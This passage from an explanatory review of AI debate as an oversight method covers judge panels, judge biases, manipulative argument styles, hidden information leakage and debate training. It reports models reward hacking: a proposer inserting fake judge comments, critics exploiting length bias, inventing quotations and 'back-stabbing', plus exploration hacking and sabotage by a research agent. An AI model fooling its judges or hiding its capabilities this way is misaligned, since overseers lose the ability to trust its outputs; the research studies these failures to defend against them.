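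### Why the two studies disagree about model judges

Rahman and colleagues were more optimistic about models. They gave GPT-4o the age, politics, education and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants and had it judge debates on the same kind of claims. With these profiles, GPT-4o was right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the profile and 77.3% when they didn't. Without a profile, it was right 69.8% of the time, about the same as people. Every type of judge did better with debate than with consultancy.

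Rahman and colleagues' main results for models compare debate with consultancy, whereas Carro and colleagues compare each judge's answers before and after debate. Kenton and colleagues found that debate can beat consultancy without improving on the judge's unaided answers. Carro and colleagues ran consultancy with only one model judge, Claude Sonnet 4. When it had no assigned belief, its final accuracy was 78.9% with debate and 76.6% with consultancy, a difference too small to count against either method.

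The debaters in the COVID-19 study also had sources to cite, which may have given the model judges information they lacked. The false beliefs differed as well. A profile of someone who doubts vaccines doesn't determine what that person would say about a particular claim, and the human skeptics began only two points behind everyone else. Carro and colleagues wrote their false views to imply the false statement, and across their experiments 83% of the models with a false view chose that statement before the debate.

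It's also unclear whether the profiles made GPT-4o judge like the people they described. After debates, it agreed with the matching person 67.9% of the time without a profile and 66.1% with one. So although the profiles made it more accurate, these judges are weak evidence about how biased people respond to debate. Rahman and colleagues tested climate claims only with model judges, so their evidence about people is limited to COVID-19 claims.

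### Panels of judges

Using several judges instead of one can make verdicts more accurate or less. According to the *Condorcet jury theorem*, if the members of a group judge independently and each is right more than half the time, the accuracy of their majority vote approaches 100% as the group grows. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (2022) emphasises that if the members are usually wrong, the majority's accuracy instead approaches zero. The people who began with a false belief about the technologies were right 44% of the time after a debate. Three independent judges with that accuracy would reach the right majority verdict only about 41% of the time.

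Juries might also make it harder for a debater to win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right, which is called *judge hacking*. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that such errors can let a dishonest debater win, and that a diverse jury may reduce the risk. A trick would have to work on most of the judges instead of just one, so adding judges who all share the same weakness doesn't help.

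Carro and colleagues tested two ways of combining verdicts. In an ordinary majority vote, each judge counts equally. In a *weighted vote*, each judge's vote counts in proportion to their confidence after the debate, and the answer with the larger total wins:

total for an answer = sum of the confidence scores of the judges who chose it

Suppose one judge chooses the true statement with a confidence of 90, and two choose the false one with confidences of 40 and 35. The false statement wins a majority vote, but the true one wins by 90 to 75 when votes are weighted by confidence.

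The researchers formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate but never met, and combined their answers afterwards. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it, while weighted votes rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. After the debate, weighted votes were right in only two more groups than majority votes. Most of the improvement came from the debate and not from the voting, since individual judges in a largely overlapping sample were right 61.3% of the time after debates.

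Discussing the debate in groups didn't improve people's accuracy further. Accuracy was 63.0% before the three to ten minutes of discussion and 62.2% after, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

Voting produced no significant gain among models. The accuracy of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 50.5% to 53.8% with a majority vote and from 52.5% to 55.3% with a weighted one. The design made a large gain unlikely, because the researchers gave two of the three copies a true view in half the panels and a false view in the other half. The majority was right after 95.5% of debates when two copies had been given the true view, and after 12.1% when two had been given the false one. Confidence was little help either, because models tended to be more confident in answers that fitted their assigned view, whether or not it was true.

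### When the minority is right

Discussion among identical models often led the minority to give in. In panels of three Claude copies, 25.8% of minority judges who started with the right answer abandoned it, while 17.7% of those who started with the wrong answer adopted the right one. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. Those who started out right gave in more often even though they were slightly more confident. The difference in switching rates was not statistically significant in the researchers' tests on three-judge panels, but these results provide no evidence that the truth had an advantage.

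The pattern reversed when panels mixed five different models and gave them varied personal profiles. In diverse panels of seven, 11.1% of judges who held a correct minority view abandoned it, while 27.8% of those who held an incorrect minority view switched to the right answer. Discussion raised these panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, while accuracy fell slightly in uniform panels. The experiment changed the models and their profiles together, so we can't tell which caused the reversal.

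Accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% when the three Claude copies had to agree, but most of that drop could come from the scoring. The researchers counted a panel as wrong if it failed to agree, which happened in about 16 of the 386 panels, and the net loss was 19 correct verdicts. A split panel is still useful to a fact-checker, because it marks a claim that needs another look.

### Why larger panels may add little

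Adding judges helps less when they make the same mistakes, as in Ji's fact-checking panel. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) measured this effect with small models that decided whether another model's answer was correct. The judges could see the reference answer and didn't read debates, so the task was easier than judging a disputed claim. The best single judge scored 89.55%, and the best of the ten possible three-member juries drawn from the top five judges scored 89.61%.

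They explain the result with a formula for the variance of a panel's error:

variance = (1/*K*) × *ε*(1 − *ε*) × [1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*]

*K* is the number of judges, *ε* is each judge's error rate, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, *ρ* is 0 and three judges together have a third of one judge's variance. If *ρ* is 0.8, which is within the range Ji found between two of the panel's members, three judges have about 87% of one judge's variance and seven have about 83%. Three judges would then be worth about 1.15 independent ones, and seven about 1.2. Carro and colleagues likewise found no significant gain in final accuracy when they increased their panels from three models to seven.

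Even this formula is optimistic about hard claims, because it describes how much a panel's verdicts vary, and a panel whose members all believe the same falsehood can be perfectly consistent. Having the small models criticise each other's verdicts didn't solve the problem. In every arrangement Laddha and colleagues tried, the panel was less accurate after discussion than its best member working alone.

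### When the debaters are much stronger than the judge

In the technology study, people were probably much less able than the debaters in the relevant respects, yet they benefited, while three small models did not. The study didn't vary the size of the gap systematically. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did so by pairing many models as judges and debaters. They gave each model one Elo rating for judging and another for debating, where the judge wins by picking the right answer. The chance that the judge wins is

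1 / (1 + 10^((debater's rating − judge's rating)/400))

A judge rated 100 points above the debaters therefore picks the right answer 64% of the time, and a judge rated equal to them picks it half the time. The researchers compared these ratings with the models' scores on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on which answers users prefer.

On questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but debates between more capable models were no harder to judge. Engels and colleagues expected this because making both debaters stronger also strengthens the honest one. The pattern was similar for hidden stories and logic problems, but on a set of yes-or-no questions, general ability made little difference for judges or debaters. These results fit Kenton and colleagues' finding that stronger debaters made the judge slightly more accurate. They don't cover debates in which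 only the dishonest side is stronger or both sides cooperate to deceive the judge.

Engels and colleagues also estimated how often a chain of models could successfully supervise a much stronger one. A trusted model judges a slightly stronger model, which then becomes the judge for the next. Every link has to work, so two links that each succeed 80% of the time succeed together only 64% of the time. For a final model rated 400 points above the first judge on Chatbot Arena, they estimated that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time, even with the best number of links, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

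This estimate comes from extending lines fitted to the ratings and assumes that the trends don't level off, so it is less certain than the measured results. Together, the two findings suggest that the judge's own ability matters more than how far ahead the debaters are. A weak judge may take a debater's word for an objection without checking it, and *When does debate help a weak judge?* recommends testing for this before using debate to reward answers to new kinds of question.

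A longer debate can partly make up for a weak judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model learned from another model's verdicts. When the first debater could reply to its critic, training with a weakened judge produced nearly the same accuracy as training with the standard judge and no reply. However, the weakened judge's verdicts were less reliable from the start, and they deteriorated during training at about the same rate as the standard judge's.

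## How a judge can be misled by the way a case is argued

An argument's length, its place on the page and its vocabulary are poor guides to whether its conclusion is true. If they still affect verdicts, a debater can exploit them to win, which is called judge hacking. A judge's preference for long speeches makes little difference when both sides write the same amount, but a debater trained to persuade that judge would have a reason to write more.

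### Length and position

Khan and colleagues found that debaters won more often when they revised their speeches after criticism, but the revised speeches were also longer, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the arguments had improved. They then had GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 write speeches of about 100, 200 or 300 words, and entered the six resulting debaters in a tournament on 291 questions. Debaters with higher word limits got clearly higher ratings from the judge, GPT-4-Turbo. Part of this preference may have been reasonable, because longer speeches have room for more evidence.

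To limit the advantage of longer speeches, the researchers asked for 100 words and discarded speeches shorter than 70 or longer than 150. A 150-word speech can still face a 70-word one, so this reduces the advantage without changing the judge's preference for length. Length seemed to matter less to human judges when both sides had the same limit. Across several rounds of trials, including one that compared speeches of 80–110 words with speeches of 300–350, human judges were right in 86% to 92% of the debates they read without asking questions.

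To measure position bias, the researchers showed the judge the same speeches twice, swapping answers A and B the second time. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy changed most, while GPT-4-Turbo's changed about as little as people's. When the swap reversed GPT-4-Turbo's verdict, its confidence was lower on average. It was still above 98% in 25% of these cases, so high confidence doesn't rule out a verdict that depends on the order of the answers.

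Judging every debate in both orders and averaging the results corrects for a judge's bias toward one position. A judge that always picks answer A then scores exactly 50%, the same as chance. For a single claim, a fact-checker could treat a verdict that changes with the order as no verdict and ask another judge.

These judges date from 2023, so the size of each bias may differ in current models. But the small judges in Carro and colleagues' 2026 study still showed position bias.

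Asking the same judge several times helps with some errors. Khan and colleagues cut GPT-4-Turbo's errors after debates by 19% by having it vote three times. After consultancies, the extra votes made it very slightly less accurate. A judge misled by a consultant will probably make the same mistake each time.

### Quotations the judge should not trust

Labelling quotations as verified or unverified helps only if the judge uses the labels. Khan and colleagues tested this on 150 questions by changing one side's verified quotations to unverified in finished debates, without changing the words. With the original instructions, the judge was about equally accurate whichever side's labels were changed, so it was not using them.

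The researchers then explained the labels more fully and reminded the judge to consider them while reasoning. Accuracy became high when the wrong side's quotations were labelled unverified and low when the right side's were. The new instructions worked, but they also made the judge depend on the labels, so an honest debater who miscopies a sentence can now lose because of it. Anyone who changes the judge or its instructions can repeat this test without running new debates.

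### Four styles of argument tested on people

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested 369 people with debates about four detective stories. One model accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, chosen because many readers had suspected them. The judges hadn't read the story. In one story, a guest at a party steals a diamond necklace and her pointed heels leave marks in the bedroom carpet, while the innocent colonel has suspiciously large pockets.

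Each side described the events, made its accusation and then gave a rebuttal, using only facts from the story. For each story, the researchers produced one plain debate and 16 in which one side argued in a manipulative style. The 16 covered four styles, each used by either the true or the false side, with two versions of each combination. There were 68 debates in all. Each participant judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

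| Style | What the side using it did | Shift towards that side, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept returning to one early point as the standard for everything else | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Relied on one of seven common errors of reasoning | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Described ordinary evidence in technical or legal terms | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
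| Length | Added another reason, with facts to support it | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

Only the combined result is statistically significant. Between 72 and 76 people judged each style, too few to show that any single style works or that one works better than another. The length style also gave judges an extra relevant reason as well as more text, and being persuaded by that reason isn't necessarily a mistake.

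### What the 8.6 points measure

When the first speaker used a manipulative style, 66.9% of judges sided with the first speaker, compared with 49.7% when the second speaker used one. The shift is half the difference between these two groups, or 8.6 percentage points.

shift = (66.9 − 49.7) / 2 = 8.6 points

In the plain debates, 70.8% of judges sided with the first speaker. Compared with that, manipulation didn't help the first speaker but helped the second a great deal. Only 72 people judged plain debates, so this difference could be chance, but the 8.6 points still shouldn't be read as a gain that either side could count on.

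In the published counts, overall accuracy was about 51% both with and without manipulation. The researchers gave each style to the true and false sides equally often, so the gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out. If only dishonest debaters used these styles, accuracy would fall. Guessing between two suspects would give 50%, so the debates did little to help judges identify the culprit even without manipulation. Judges with stronger evidence might be harder to sway.

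Liu and colleagues also filtered the manipulated debates. They showed each debate to six model judges, kept it only if at least one judge moved towards the manipulating side and none moved away, and otherwise generated it again. The result therefore describes manipulation that had already worked on a model, so the average effect of these styles is probably smaller. The selected cases are still relevant to training, because training debaters to win also selects for whatever moves the judge.

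Speaking order seemed to matter even more than style. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the order never changed within a story, and the truthful side spoke first in the two stories where judges did best, so the experiment can't separate the effect of order from the difficulty of the stories. Running each story in both orders, as Khan and colleagues did with their model judges, would have separated the two.

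### Judges who noticed the manipulation

After giving a verdict, participants said whether they had noticed biased argument. About 55% of those who judged manipulated debates said they had, but so did 49% of those who judged plain ones. Only 30% of the judges of manipulated debates correctly named the side responsible.

Participants who named the manipulating side as biased had sided with it less often than the others (48% versus 63%), but they were no better at finding the culprit (52% versus 51%). The manipulating side was telling the truth half the time, so rejecting it for its style could cause as many wrong verdicts as it prevented. Participants said which side was biased after deciding the case, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

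Knowing about a style of argument in advance did not protect judges from being misled by it, and neither did experience of judging debates. The most confident judges were right less than half the time.

Judges who explained their verdict by pointing to physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. In the necklace story, the figures were 85% and 25%, because many of the judges who gave other reasons settled on the colonel's pockets. Telling judges to focus on physical evidence looks promising, but most of the explanations that cited it came from the two easier stories. In manipulated debates, judges who cited it still sided with the manipulating debater 69% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist covering evidence, logic and replies to counterarguments, similar to ones proposed for courts, but they haven't tested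 it.

### What a debater's word probabilities reveal

If people can't reliably spot a bad argument from its wording, software might be able to detect one from the probability the language model gave each token as it wrote. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) tested whether low probabilities mark weak arguments. One copy of GPT-4o-mini argued for a range of scores for a student essay and another challenged its case. GPT-5-mini then rated how well each copy had followed instructions, justified its claims and used evidence from the essay.

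Both debaters' probabilities started high, fell sharply within about 50 tokens, levelled off and became erratic near the end. The ratings rose with the probabilities, with an average correlation of 0.34 for the proposer and 0.18 for the critic. These correlations are the best results from many ways of summarising the probabilities, so they are probably somewhat too high.

The researchers also used the probabilities to try to detect serious failures, such as invented evidence or self-contradiction. Given one response with such a failure and one without, they would identify the bad one about 80% of the time for the proposer and 63% for the critic, compared with 50% by guessing.

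Despite the title, none of the debaters was told to lie, and the experiment didn't compare the probabilities with whether the final score was correct. Keramati and colleagues propose tests on mathematics and factual questions but haven't reported any. Token probabilities also measure how predictable the wording is, so a fluent false claim could score well. For now, the method might be useful for choosing which of a proposer's arguments to check first. It is least informative about critics, whose objections a weak judge may accept without checking.

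### True statements that still steer the judge

A debater can also influence a judge without exploiting style or saying anything false. In an example from Holland and colleagues, a debater correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe and has several kinds of evidence to choose from. To make the judge also blame poor maintenance, the debater can choose the evidence that suggests neglect. The judge then reaches the right verdict but also forms a view about maintenance that the debate never tested.

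The same could happen in the Halvern debate. The opponent needs to cite only one or two of the 400 houses with lead pipes to defeat the claim. If it cites only houses that the council owned, the journalist may conclude that the council neglected its tenants, even if private landlords were just as slow.

Holland and colleagues describe this as an optimisation problem. The debater chooses a strategy to

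maximise Φ + *λ*Ψ, while keeping Φ at or above *γ*

Φ is the debater's chance of winning, and Ψ is the amount of information the judge receives about the hidden matter. The weight *λ* is how much the debater cares about the hidden matter, and *γ* is the lowest chance of winning it will accept. There are often many ways to win, so the debater can pick the one that best serves its other aim. If the two aims conflicted, the debater would be less able to steer the judge.

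In doubly-efficient debate, where Alice reports probabilities and Bob can challenge them, Alice can provably leak information about a hidden hypothesis. She adds a small amount *Δ* to her probabilities if the hypothesis is true and subtracts it if it is false. Bob's estimates are imprecise, so he has to tolerate small differences. If *Δ* is small enough, Alice's chance of winning hardly changes. The leaked information grows roughly in proportion to *Δ*² × *T*, where *T* is the number of steps, until the record has revealed most of the information about the hypothesis.

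This particular method would probably be slow. Even when errors hardly spread from step to step (*K* = 1), the proof's safe range for *Δ* is below 1/2,400, so *Δ*² × *T* reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps. The theorem also covers a slightly different case from the bridge example, because Alice shades her probabilities while the bridge debater chooses among true statements. It also concerns what someone could infer from the record, not what a judge would come to believe. The bridge example is persuasive without the theorem, but nobody has shown how strong the effect is on real judges.

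### Whether an opponent can undo the effect

Debate relies on the opponent to expose misleading arguments. The detective-story experiment didn't test whether this works, because Liu and colleagues kept the other side's speeches exactly as they were in the plain debate, so nobody objected to the manipulative style. The results from judges who recognised the manipulating side suggest that a warning might weaken its influence, but they don't show that accuracy would recover.

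Warnings could also backfire. Almost half the judges of plain debates reported bias that the researchers hadn't put there, so a dishonest debater might easily persuade a judge that an honest opponent was being manipulative. An objection to the content, such as "The pockets don't explain the heel marks," is safer because the judge can check it. Complaining that an opponent is using jargon doesn't bear on who took the necklace. A proper test would add true objections to some manipulated debates and false accusations to some plain ones, then compare the judges' accuracy in each.

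A debater may fail to use even a good opportunity to reply. Khan and colleagues examined the debates that human judges got wrong and found that in 26% of them, the honest debater had failed to answer the other side adequately. In 25%, the judge had misread the debate or missed key evidence.

In one proof that an objection can work, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge a drift in Alice's probabilities over the last *W* steps, as well as an error in a single step. Random errors tend to cancel out over many steps, but a steady push in one direction doesn't. Checking 100 steps together can therefore expose a push about ten times smaller than checking one step can. Under the theorem's conditions, an honest Alice wins at least 60% of the time, while one who pushes by a detectable amount wins less than 1% of the time. However, the judge has to check the whole run of steps.

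This works because the judge can compare Alice's probabilities with samples of human judgement, and because the rules reward Bob for exposing the drift. Ordinary debates lack that reward. In Halvern, the defender could correct the false impression about the council by naming private houses that also had lead pipes. But each of those houses is more evidence against the defender's own claim, so a defender who wants to win won't mention them.

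## Training debaters to win

The 2018 argument for honesty is about trained debaters, but most of the debaters described so far were only prompted. A prompted model may miss both the best case for the truth and the best way to fool the judge. Training should make it better at finding both, so trained debaters are a harder test of whether honesty helps a debater win.

A fact-checking system succeeds if its verdicts are accurate, but a developer who trains a model by debate mainly wants the model's answers to improve, because the finished model will answer without an opponent or a judge.

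### Self-play on hidden stories

An early attempt, described by Radhakrishnan in Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael had more success a year later, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to debate questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. Each debater had an assigned side and spoke twice. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they tuned on human verdicts from earlier studies, partly because the untuned version agreed with consultants 72% of the time.

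The debater first learned to imitate transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters, then practised against itself. At each of its turns, the researchers sampled two speeches for the same side, played out the debate after each one, and recorded how confident the judge ended up in that side. They fed the results into a variant of *direct preference optimisation*, which makes a model more likely to produce the better of two responses. The standard method uses only which response was better. Theirs also used the size of the difference:

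target preference for speech 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(*r*₁ − *r*₂)))

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the judge's final confidence after each speech. If they are 0.80 and 0.60, the target is 80%. If they are 0.61 and 0.60, the target is 52%, so a small difference between the speeches has little influence on training.

The trained debater won 67% of its debates against versions from other stages of training, while the version that had only imitated transcripts won 31%. The judge's accuracy rose by four points. Consultants trained in a similar way also became more persuasive, convincing the judge 50% of the time instead of 36%, but the judge became no more accurate.

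The debaters had learned to quote almost twice as much of the story, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves. The debaters' skill also transferred better to a judge they hadn't trained with, apparently because the consultants had learned what worked on one particular judge. Across the stages of training, debaters' win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants.

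Most of debate's advantage came from hearing both sides, and rebuttals added little. Averaged over training, the judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant and 77% with debate. When it read two opposed consultants, neither of whom had seen the other's speeches, it was right 75% of the time. Because the researchers assigned the sides, the experiment didn't test whether a debater free to choose its answer would learn to choose the true one.

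### A proposer and a critic that share one model

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind let the model choose its answer and hid nothing from the judge. One copy of a Gemini 2.5 Flash model, the proposer, solved a competition-style mathematics problem, and another copy criticised the solution. The two copies shared weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so a single model learned both jobs. Each could reason privately before writing.

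The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed unchanged throughout training. It could solve about 67% of the problems on its own. The proposer began slightly below that level and soon passed it.

The judge read the problem, the solution and the critique, and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The proposer's reward *r* was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − *r*. For example:

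| Invented case | Votes for the answer | Proposer's reward | Critic's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, critic misses the error | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Wrong answer, critic explains the error | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| Right answer, critic quibbles | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.125 |

Training makes responses with high rewards more likely. In the first two rows, the critic gains 0.625 by finding the error, and the proposer loses the same amount. Neither reward depends on the correct answer, which the researchers used only to measure progress.

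### Rising reward and falling accuracy

The researchers also trained the model with the same judge but no critic, and with a program that compared its answers with the correct ones. Here are the highest accuracies on problems outside the training set:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Answer checking | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and answer checking, though the gain was only two points. More importantly, accuracy levelled off near its peak with a critic, whereas with the judge alone it fell after the peak while the reward kept rising. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task well.

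To track the judge's reliability, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC):

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

*TP* is the number of right answers the judge accepts, *TN* the number of wrong answers it rejects, *FP* the number of wrong answers it accepts, and *FN* the number of right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

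Suppose 70 of a model's 100 answers are right. Early in training, the judge accepts 63 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones, so the average reward is 0.72 and the MCC is 0.61. Later, the model has learned to write more convincingly, and the judge accepts 69 right answers and 27 wrong ones. The reward has risen to 0.96 and the MCC has dropped to 0.20, though the model is no better at mathematics. Right answers now receive only slightly more reward on average than wrong ones, so further training can lower accuracy.

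The model trained without a critic learned to insert fake comments from the judge or a critic into its solutions. About 90% of its solutions contained them when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic present, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer and the proposer did not develop the same tricks, though it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

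A developer without an answer key would see only the rising reward and wouldn't know when to stop training, so the two-point difference between the peaks understates how much debate could help in practice. The difference is also less certain than it looks, because the researchers combined four debate runs and three runs with the judge alone, had only one run with answer checking, and treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. Debate also took longer to peak, because half of each batch went to training the critic and the model had to learn in smaller steps.

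In another test, the researchers instructed the proposer to give wrong answers. It did so at first, sometimes revealing the instruction with remarks like "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then brought peak accuracy back to about the usual level, with or without a critic, so reward can apparently override an instruction to mislead. The researchers call this a mild test, and it doesn't show that debate would remove a habit of deception a model learned in earlier training.

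### The critic that won by writing more

These results depended on a word limit for the critic. In preliminary runs without one, its critiques grew much longer, and it won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's bias toward longer arguments, which Khan and colleagues had measured in an earlier model judge. The proposer's accuracy collapsed. When the critic wins whether or not the solution is correct, the proposer gets no more reward for a correct solution than for a wrong one, so it can't learn from the verdicts.

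The researchers then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words in separate runs and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to any excess. All three limits prevented the collapse, though the critic was more aggressive at 150 words. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players. A word limit is a crude restraint, since some subtle errors take more than 150 words to explain.

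The limits didn't make the critic honest. One version of its instructions was to confirm correct solutions, and another was to give the strongest evidence against every solution. Training produced the same behaviour under both, because the reward never favoured agreeing. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely later. It learned to point out steps the proposer had skipped, but also to quibble over the wording of problems. With a weakened judge, it invented quotations from the proposer's solution and wrote in capitals.

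The post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares the ideal critic to a defence lawyer who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. The researchers accept that the critic may lie, because they keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. This is reasonable for training, but it would be a bad way to build a critic for a fact-checking service, whose readers would see the false objections.

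Part of the difficulty may lie with the judge. In a separate experiment, the researchers used the answer key to reward the critic, and it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, so recognising correct solutions was easier than persuading the judge.

### When the judge rejects right answers

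Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) got a less reassuring result from a similar design in *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*. They trained Qwen3-30B to propose and criticise solutions to school competition problems, with the weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. Debate raised the proposer's accuracy more than the judge alone did, but less than answer checking did. In the longer of the two debate formats, however, the judge's accuracy fell sharply after about 50 training steps because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

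The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the longer format, where it spoke both before and after the proposer's reply, it developed what the researchers call a *back-stab* strategy. It first said the solution seemed correct, then attacked it in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer answer.

The proposer's accuracy can rise even while the judge gets worse, because training compares several attempts at the same problem. Wells and colleagues used eight attempts and subtracted the average reward from each attempt's reward. Suppose four of the eight are right, and the judge accepts right solutions 10% of the time and wrong ones 2% of the time. The average reward is 0.06, so right solutions score on average 0.04 above it and wrong ones 0.04 below. The proposer learns to prefer right answers even though the judge rejects 90% of them. Such a judge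 can be useful for training, but it would be useless for fact-checking because people read the verdict itself.

Both studies found judge hacking, but it led to opposite errors. In DeepMind's study, the proposer caused more false acceptances when there was no critic. In the study by Wells and colleagues, the critic caused more false rejections, which the researchers attribute to the critic speaking last and having no reward for honest criticism. Both conditions were also present in DeepMind's main experiment, so they can't be a complete explanation.

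The setups differed in other ways that could matter. DeepMind's critics were limited to 150 words. DeepMind's problems were also harder for its model, so the model had more to learn about both solving and criticising. Qwen could already solve most of the easier problems, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues believe this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. When Qwen also served as the judge, it was nearly perfect at the start, and debate had no clear advantage over the judge alone.

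Wells and colleagues present their result as an illustration. The published curves come from one run of each method, and they had spent more effort improving the prompts for debate than for the judge alone. They suggest penalising the critic when the proposer exposes a spurious objection, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time, but they hadn't yet tested either change.

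### Whether the critic itself needs to improve

Full training is expensive, so Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, imitated it by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting among them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 problems in coding, visual puzzles and formal proof, and 50 critiques of each solution. After reading each critique, a weaker model estimated the probability that the solution was right. The researchers could strengthen the proposer by picking the best-scoring of several solutions, and the critic by picking the most damaging of several critiques. Khan and colleagues had used a similar method to study the judge's accuracy, but Gould and colleagues measured how often the selected solution was right.

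Picking the solutions that the judge liked best lowered accuracy on the coding problems when there was no critic. Adding an ordinary prompted critic fixed this. Picking the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference. An invented case shows how this can happen:

| | Judge's score alone | Scores after three critiques | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solution | 0.9 | 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
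| Right solution | 0.7 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Without a critique, the judge prefers the wrong solution. With the average critique, the right solution wins by 0.2. The strongest critique widens that lead to 0.4 but doesn't change which solution wins. In a follow-up analysis, averaging scores over many critiques helped a lot, while selecting the strongest critique usually added little.

Stronger critiques helped on five of the ten coding problems, mostly by finding a specific input on which the program failed. One problem asked how many random moves it takes, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The proposer had guessed a formula that happened to fit the example in the question. For a centre with two outer points, the formula gives 6. A weak critique also calculated 6 and found no fault there, and the judge put the chance that the program was right at 59%. A stronger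 critique calculated 4, and the judge lowered its estimate to zero. The correct average is 5: one move out, one back and an average of three more to reach the other point. The judge was right to reject the program, but it relied on a wrong calculation that it evidently hadn't checked.

By contrast, DeepMind's early trials suggest that the critic should learn. Critics that stayed fixed while the proposer trained gave results similar to or worse than having no critic, possibly because the proposer could learn what a fixed critic tended to miss. Gould and colleagues' method selects from a fixed set of solutions, so it can't teach a proposer anything or teach a critic a habit that works on every problem, such as writing in capitals. They acknowledge this limit and that their method could have missed small benefits from a stronger critic.

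### Training with one of the provable protocols

All these experiments used simple formats, but in *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models in prover-estimator debate, where one debater splits a claim into parts and the other says how likely each part is to be true. They used two copies of Llama 3.2 1B and questions about long stories. A much stronger model checked the final small claim. They updated the estimator five times for each prover update, because the theory recommends updating the estimator more often.

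The debaters settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information, rather than learning to play honestly. Guan and Hou conclude that even when a protocol rewards honesty at equilibrium, training may never reach that equilibrium, and they argue that model size isn't the only cause of this failure.

The experiment is a weak test of the protocol. A model with one billion parameters may be unable to split a question sensibly or estimate probabilities, and before training the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. Guan and Hou also rewarded the estimator for accurate probabilities instead of using the protocol's zero-sum payoffs. The protocol's guarantees don't apply with those rewards, but the failure still shows that many conditions must be met before a protocol that works in a proof also works with trained models.

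### What would justify calling a trained model honest

Buhl and colleagues set out what a developer would have to establish before relying on debate training. Their paper sketches a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The system is an AI research agent that works in a sealed data centre and might sabotage its research, for example by reporting false results. They define honesty as giving correct answers, so a sincere mistake also counts against the agent. The developer would have to defend four claims:

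1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play.
2. When debaters play that well, their answers are wrong in at most a small share of cases.
3. The error rate stays low while the system is in use.
4. Errors at that rate can't add up to unacceptable harm.

The first claim is hard to establish because of *exploration hacking*, in which a model deliberately avoids strategies that would earn it a high reward, so that training never reinforces them. For example, a critic might know a decisive objection but never raise it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues matched proposers and critics from different stages of training and saw no clear improvement in either after about 40% of the run. This suggests training had settled, but better arguments may still have been available. Buhl and colleagues propose training the critic further against a fixed proposer to see whether the proposer's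 reward falls. They say nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking reliably.

The second claim depends on the judge and the protocol. Random mistakes by human judges should average out over training, but biases that many judges share will not. The protocol must also deal with obfuscated arguments and with debaters who use the same word in different senses within an argument. For the third claim, the developer would keep judging and retraining the system while it is in use.

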